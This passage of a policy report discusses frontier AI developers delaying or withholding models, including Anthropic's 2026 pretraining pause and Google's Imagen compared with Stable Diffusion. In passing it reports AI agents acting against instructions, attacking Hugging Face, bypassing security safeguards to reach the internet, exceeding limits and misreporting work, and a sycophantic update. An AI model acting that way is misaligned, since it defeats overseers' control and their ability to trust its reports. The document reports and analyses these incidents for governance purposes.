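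This last explanation is probably part of the truth, and it makes the decision easier to believe. The decision served both commercial interest and safety, as did Meta's closing of the Galactica demo. A desire to look careful explains less, because OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that reported worse honesty, weaker resistance to jailbreaks before it adjusted the models' refusals, and a higher risk rating. Mowshowitz, who does not admire the model, gave the company credit for admitting the rating.

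## Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model. OpenAI, by contrast, trained and tested GPT-6.1 Astra before cancelling it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also asked for laws to slow down every leading developer.

### Training, release or both?

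News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) combined the two into a six-week delay of the public release. The essay describes three separate measures.

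| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the weights and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

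The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

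The pause in releases affects models further along in development and had already delayed some launches. Amodei gave no date for completing the misuse classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of dangerous use, so Anthropic is withholding these models rather than postponing them. He described the limit on internal use in the past tense, so it may already have ended.

Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. Anthropic's previous training pause, which Fortune (2026) reported in early September, came after its agents took real-world actions against instructions. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, responded to that pause and OpenAI's by asking the companies to act "proactively" next time.

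*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, over the weekend before the essay appeared, rumours spread among industry insiders that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. Even if the rumours were true, the breakthrough would probably not explain the delay, because pretraining had been due to start in November and Anthropic had most likely moved the date before that weekend.

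### Delaying a model that does not exist yet

When a developer withholds a finished model, the weights remain on its machines. Somebody can steal them, an employee can misuse them, or the model can take unauthorised actions during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. None of this can happen before pretraining, because there are no weights yet. Anthropic therefore has good reason to improve its security before pretraining begins. It could not recall a stolen copy of the weights, just as Microsoft could not recall WizardLM-2.

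The drawback of delaying training is that nobody can test the new model yet. Anthropic can spend December improving its alignment methods, but it can try them only on the models it has, and they may work less well on a more capable one. Defenders also cannot use the new model to find flaws in their software, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview, until it is trained.

Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic gave up. It published test scores for Mythos Preview, which let people later check how quickly rivals caught up, but none for the delayed model. Anthropic also need not leave its computers idle for the six weeks. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such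 a public deception.

That reply is a convincing argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker against the suspicion that the schedule was merely convenient. Training plans change often, and Anthropic's own staff might disagree about whether the run could have started in November.

### Staff, security and a 14-day wait

Several of Anthropic's other measures are easier to check, at least from inside the company. In recent months it had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train models and run them for customers. More than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These transfers may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, since they take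 experienced people away from making models more capable.

Anthropic also made its models harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, so it is weak evidence of how secure the systems are now.

Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They could probably tell whether the company had delayed pretraining and improved its security. How much this helps the public depends on what they are allowed to publish.

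The newest measure concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and the wait may get longer.

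Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on 1 March. Its staff could test the model immediately, but could not ask it to design a better training method until 15 March. Until then, they could keep using the previous model. Anthropic would therefore lose only the extra progress that the new model would have made in those two weeks. That loss would be larger the more the new model improved on the previous one.

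### The rules Amodei wants for everyone

Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
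- Every frontier company admits independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- The government slows development as a whole when safety falls behind.

The fourth principle calls for a wait that has the same purpose as Anthropic's 14-day trial but is four to six times as long. Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds another, with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei believes AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous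 for any company to allow it. He intends the wait to set a limit somewhere between these two extremes.

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers the first because he thinks the current science of risk assessment cannot determine whether a model is safe enough without judgement calls. An agency can measure computing power more easily than safety, so a limit on it should cause fewer disputes, but it gives companies no advantage for being careful.

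Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but strongly agrees on both points.

A law would partly solve the problem that Amodei had compared to the prisoner's dilemma, because American rivals would have to wait too, though Chinese developers would not. Amodei estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every 60-day wait set American companies back by its full length, three would use up a six-month lead. The real loss should be smaller, since work continues during each wait, but the calculation shows why Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep export controls. He had proposed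 both in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

### The promise Anthropic weakened in February

In February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the new version weakened the company's promise to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now made "no commitments, only statements of intent".

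In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model because it decided that its safety measures were not good enough for it. The delay was close to what the company's old promise described, and showed that Anthropic could still stop without being obliged to. It may have acted earlier than a formal rule would have required, since the model did not yet exist and nobody could have measured its capabilities.

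Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. When Amodei announced the delay, he made the January decision depend on whether the company is "satisfied", but he did not name a test it has to pass. A written commitment is most useful when there is pressure to break it, and that pressure has probably grown. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, and its new shareholders may be less patient than its founders. Amodei's fifth principle would require every company to follow a rule much like the one Anthropic had weakened for itself.

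### Critics who want a longer stop

Anthropic was already in dispute with many people who worry about AI safety. Nolan reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

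Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and supported its proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators. He and his colleagues also estimated how much time the various delays would buy, using their own model of AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
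| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first figure is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Pretraining can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which recovers much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and the other estimates are highly uncertain. The estimates also measure only how much later AI reaches a given level of ability. Amodei's main stated purpose was to secure the weights and improve alignment, and if Anthropic does both in six weeks, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it slows AI progress by only two days.

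Lifland's larger objection is that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50, but he revised this to 85 after the second, and he insists that the car has to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

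Amodei answered that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop". This position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June call for a global pause, reported by Axios, unless the company meant only a pause that every country would join.

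He also defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He conceded that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, a bad trade-off if, as he thinks, even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

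The critics are right that the measures slow AI development very little. Their case against the delay itself is weaker, because it made Anthropic somewhat more careful and could make it easier to ask for a longer delay next time.

### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. Anthropic had offered the shares to the public at $83, and they had fallen below that price the week before.

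The rise in Anthropic's share price is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to lose it many customers, but the evidence is weak because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were already volatile. Buyers may also have been reacting to the weekend's rumours, which implied that Anthropic had a remarkable new capability, or to the prospect of a law that would slow its rivals as well.

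The delay may have hurt Anthropic's business even if the company's price rose. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose sales next year and still be worth more today if investors think that careful security makes a disaster less likely. Investors may also have agreed with Lifland that the delay was too short to matter much.

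### OpenAI and Google

Within hours, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, possibly in response. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

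Amodei wants to control how fast models improve, while Altman and Brockman want to control how far models surpass people. Altman and Brockman's limit would be hard to apply because somebody would have to decide which abilities count. A model can be far better than people at mathematics and still misunderstand what a customer wants.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Neither that article nor *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a new delay in OpenAI's November proposals. Landymore compared Altman's worry to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace.

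The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for the recent leap in its Gemini models. Amodei wants to slow that process across the industry, but Anthropic's 14-day delay does not slow it at Google.

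## Does holding a model back matter if others release one?

Anthropic's 14-day wait does not bind Google. Any developer that holds a model back alone meets the same objection, that somebody else will release a similar one and the restraint will have achieved nothing. The argument depends on three premises:

1. An equivalent will soon appear.
2. It will be as easy to obtain as the withheld model would have been, and as little guarded.
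3. Nothing useful will happen in the meantime.

If any of these claims is false, holding the model back may do some good. Critics usually defend only the first. Google's image generator Imagen is a good test of all three, because a rival model's weights became public about three months after Google described Imagen.

### How Imagen and Stable Diffusion make pictures

Google announced Imagen, a system that turns a written description into a picture, in May 2022 (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*). Like VASA-1, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

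A language model called T5-XXL, which Google had already published, first converts the description into numbers. One network uses these numbers to make a 64 × 64 pixel picture, and two more enlarge it to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024. The team found that a larger language model improved the pictures more than a larger picture-making network did.

Imagen also exaggerates the effect of the description, as VASA-1 does with sound. This makes the picture fit the words better but pushes pixel values outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Cutting them off at the limits would turn both 1.6 and 3 into 1 and lose the difference between them. Imagen instead sets a wider limit at each step, cuts the values off there and divides them all by that limit. With a limit of 2, 1.6 becomes 0.8 and 3 becomes 1.

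Stable Diffusion grew out of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The paper's main idea was to compress pictures first. A 512 × 512 colour picture contains 786,432 numbers, and Stable Diffusion's compressed version contains 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The model removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder then expands the result into a full picture. This saves so much computing that the model can run on a home graphics card and make a picture in a few seconds.

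### What Google published and what it kept

Google's paper gave the sizes of Imagen's networks, the training settings and outlines of the code for the most important steps. About 400 million of the captioned pictures used in training came from LAION-400M, a public collection. Google did not release the weights, the full code or the other 460 million captioned training pictures, which came from its own collections.

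Stable Diffusion borrowed a little from Google's Imagen paper. Rombach's team had at first trained the part that reads the description together with the rest of the model. For Stable Diffusion they used a ready-made text reader and left it unchanged, "as suggested in the Imagen paper", according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Stability AI, the start-up that paid for the training, also credited ideas from Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. But the main method was five months older than Google's paper, so Stable Diffusion would probably have appeared at about the same time without the paper.

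Three models that anyone could download have some claim to be Imagen's equivalent.

| Weights public | Model | How well it matches Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Rombach's first large text-to-image model | Same purpose, but people comparing the two methods strongly preferred Imagen's pictures |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Realistic pictures, but no legible writing and poor results on requests such as a red cube on a blue sphere |
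| 28 April 2023 | DeepFloyd IF | Imagen's design, with the same kind of language model |

Rombach and colleagues also offered a web demo of the April model. The August date comes from Willison (2022), *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, and the April 2023 date from Willison (2023). DeepFloyd IF scored 6.66 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, according to Maginative's *Stability AI Unveils DeepFloyd IF, a Groundbreaking Text-to-Image Model for Research*. Imagen had scored 7.27.

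The lag is therefore minus one month, three months or 11 months, depending on how good the equivalent has to be. Three months is the fairest figure for misuse, because a harasser needs a believable picture of a person more than legible text in the image. Google's paper disclosed enough for DeepFloyd's team, backed by Stability AI, to rebuild Imagen within 11 months.

### Did Google's restraint change anything?

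Google gave two reasons for not releasing Imagen's code or a public demo. It feared that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation. It was also worried about the training data, which included LAION-400M, a dataset in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's informal checks, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

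Stable Diffusion's release did not remove the concern about bias, because Google would still have been responsible for what its own service showed people.

On misuse, the first premise was correct and the second was an understatement. Stable Diffusion was easier to obtain than a demo of Imagen would have been, and it had much weaker safeguards. It lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported before the public release. Stability AI included a program that removed unwanted pictures, but its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said users could "readily" adjust the program's settings. The licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. CompVis listed impersonation and sexual content among the foreseeable misuses and warned that the training data contained adult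 material.

The worst of these misuses soon became common. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 illegal under British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them. That December, researchers at Stanford University identified more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied Stable Diffusion's training images.

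Google's restraint prevented none of this. At most, it spared people three months of abuse by those who could have got past the filters on a Google demo. If Google had released the weights, offenders would have had a better model three months earlier, so withholding the weights did more good than withholding a demo. Imagen was weakest at drawing people. When raters were asked which looked more real, they chose its picture over a genuine photograph just under 40% of the time, and about 44% when the pictures contained no people.

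Google's warning about the training data evidently did not change a competitor's plans. Google publicised the audit's findings in its paper, but Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a larger collection from the same source.

### How quickly open models catch up

Imagen's three-month lag is close to the usual gap between closed language models and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates the gap with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the day a closed model first reached the open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from those with secret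 questions.

| Estimate | Average or current lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months (93 days) |

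Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 differ because its main method is lenient. It counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random selection of the test results. The stricter version requires a higher score.

The difference between public and private tests matters more. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide to what a downloaded model can do on an unfamiliar task, and on those tests the lag is around nine months.

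Raschka's figure also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company worried only about American rivals would have had about twice as long a lead, but criminals can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

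These figures support the first premise for average ability over about a year. They are less useful for a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing, as Claude Mythos Preview was at building exploits. They also measure the delay from a closed model's release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer has a model for four months before releasing it, an open equivalent that appears four months after the release comes eight months after the developer first had the ability.

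### Rivals respond to each other's decisions

The futility argument treats the rival's release as something that will happen whatever the developer does. Suppose five companies can each build a certain model, and each independently has a 30% chance of releasing it this year. If one of them decides not to, the chance that at least one of the other four does is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If one company holds back, there is therefore a 24% chance that the public gets no such model this year. If 20 companies could build it, the chance would be only about 0.1%. The argument that someone else will release one anyway is strong when many developers can build the model and weak when only two or three can, as is usually the case just after a breakthrough.

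One developer's release can help or push others to release their own. A launch can make rivals hurry, as Anthropic feared in 2022, and other developers can learn from a public model, as the makers of Alpaca did from an OpenAI model. A published method also helps others build an equivalent, as it did with DeepFloyd IF. Some equivalents exist partly because of such releases and publications, so a developer that withholds both its model and its method may get a longer lag than the averages suggest.

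### Marginal risk and its baseline

A more careful version of the objection is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. People made fake sexual pictures with photo-editing software long before Imagen, so not every such picture made with an image generator counts as added harm. But generators make these pictures faster and cheaper to produce, and they let people without skill make hundreds of them.

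The answer depends on the date of the comparison. In May 2022, a downloadable Imagen would have added considerably to the danger of misuse, because the open models available were much worse. By September, anyone could run Stable Diffusion at home, and a filtered Imagen on Google's servers would have added almost no new danger. Google still waited until November to offer a very limited version in a test app, and it began offering Imagen to business customers in 2023. By then, bias and possible damage to Google's reputation were better reasons for caution than misuse.

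Marginal risk is a poor way to judge a series of releases, because small additions build up. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing harm, they increase it by 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a developer that waits for a competitor to go first can truthfully report that its model adds little. The release of Kimi K2 made it easier for OpenAI to report this about gpt-oss.

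### What a delay can achieve

The third premise, that nothing useful happens in the interval, is the weakest, because defenders may be able to use the time even if an equivalent model is certain to arrive. With Claude Mythos Preview, companies repaired hundreds of flaws in their own software before attackers could download a comparable model. This works when the danger comes from specific faults that somebody can fix, but no repair can stop a person's face from appearing in a fake picture.

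Developers can also use the delay to build detectors for AI-generated content, but a detector trained on a withheld model's output may miss a rival's. The delay is more useful if the developer shares samples with people who run large websites, and if rivals' models leave similar traces in their output. Google had little time to do this with Imagen, and Stable Diffusion may well have left different traces because it works on compressed images.

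Laws and customs usually take longer still. The Take It Down Act, the US federal law that criminalizes publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, took effect in May 2025, 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Delaying the release by three months would not have closed that gap. But some rules need much less time. A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity within weeks, and a school can decide how to handle fake pictures of pupils before the first case.

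The most dependable benefit of holding a model back is that fewer people misuse it. OpenAI probably gained this benefit by keeping voice cloning out of ChatGPT. In September 2023, 13 months after Stable Diffusion's release, about 24 million people visited a group of 34 websites and services that offered to remove the clothes from photos, according to the research company Graphika. It linked their growth to better and more accessible open image models. The people who most wanted such pictures could make them as soon as Stable Diffusion was released, but a mass audience came only after somebody had built a simple service. A company that keeps a dangerous feature out of a popular product can therefore prevent casual abuse long after people can download the first equivalent.

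Waiting also deprives artists, teachers and people with disabilities of a useful tool, and keeps independent researchers from looking for faults in the model. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people have arranged to do in that time. In its paper, Google promised future work on a way to open such models to outside checks without unrestricted access, but did not name any defence that the delay was meant to give people time to prepare.

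### Is "too dangerous to release" advertising?

Some critics think developers call models dangerous because it makes them sound powerful. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Nolan recounts that OpenAI kept the full model from most researchers but let selected news outlets try a demo. Reporters could write about its abilities, but few scientists could test them. Many academics thought the stated risk was exaggerated, some called the announcement a publicity stunt, and one AI publication printed an open letter asking for the model's release. OpenAI also had a reason to want attention, since it set up a profit-making arm the following month and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July.

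Google's announcement of Imagen had a similar effect, whatever its purpose. The public saw attractive selected pictures, such as a corgi in a house made of sushi, but could not request others. The paper also included random samples and human ratings, so readers did not have to rely on the selected pictures alone.

Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. His reply is convincing about what OpenAI did after the announcement, since a company interested only in headlines had no need to publish four versions over nine months and then report that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI may also have enjoyed the publicity, and its decision to give journalists early access is hard to explain by safety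 alone.

The charge that these decisions are advertising is most plausible when a company announces an impressive ability, lets nobody check it and soon sells the model. It fits other cases much less well. Microsoft did not make itself look better by admitting that it had forgotten to test WizardLM-2, and a report that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits and misreported its work would attract few customers. Outside testing is the best answer to the charge, because it can show whether a danger is real whatever the company's motive. If independent testers find that a model can break into computer networks, the public needs protection from it even if the announcement was also good for business.

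### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI itself described its caution over GPT-2 as excessive. In a post on its approach to safety, the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It had therefore thought the best preparation was to treat existing models, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", meaning releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

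Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused it of rewriting history. He said that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that no part of the decision was based on a belief in sudden jumps. OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports him, because none of the misuses it listed, such as spam, requires general intelligence or a sudden jump to it.

His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that a company should keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI. GPT-2 caused little visible harm, but that does not settle the disagreement. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm that a delay would prevent, and the delay costs $1 million. The delay prevents $2 million of harm on average, so it is a good decision, but in 98 cases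 out of 100 it will look unnecessary afterwards.

OpenAI's side also has a good argument that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Developers learn things from real users that they miss in testing, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update showed. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and the changes are small, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one to the next. It also works better for hosted models than for open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

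Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of OpenAI, said the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and a way to hype general intelligence. OpenAI has faced the same accusation both for holding a model back and for explaining why it should release models sooner, so the accusation is little help in judging which choice was right.

### The models nobody hears about

This report covers only cases that became public, so its sample is biased. A company can finish a model, decide it is too dangerous and never mention it. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones may be too low.

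Withholding a model may also work better if the company doesn't announce it. When Google published Imagen's pictures and method, rivals learned that such results were possible and roughly how to get them. A company that says nothing doesn't give rivals this information. The known cases may therefore make withholding look less effective than it is. However, if the decision is secret, outsiders can't check it, warn the people at risk or prepare defences. A company may also keep quiet about a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

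The same problem affects the lags, because nobody can measure one until an equivalent appears. A critic who counts only the models that rivals have already matched will always find that rivals caught up, and may also underestimate how long they took. Suppose a company withholds three models. Rivals match one after three months and another after six, while the third still has no equivalent after ten. The two completed lags average 4.5 months, but even if a match for the third appeared tomorrow, the average for all three would be more than six months.
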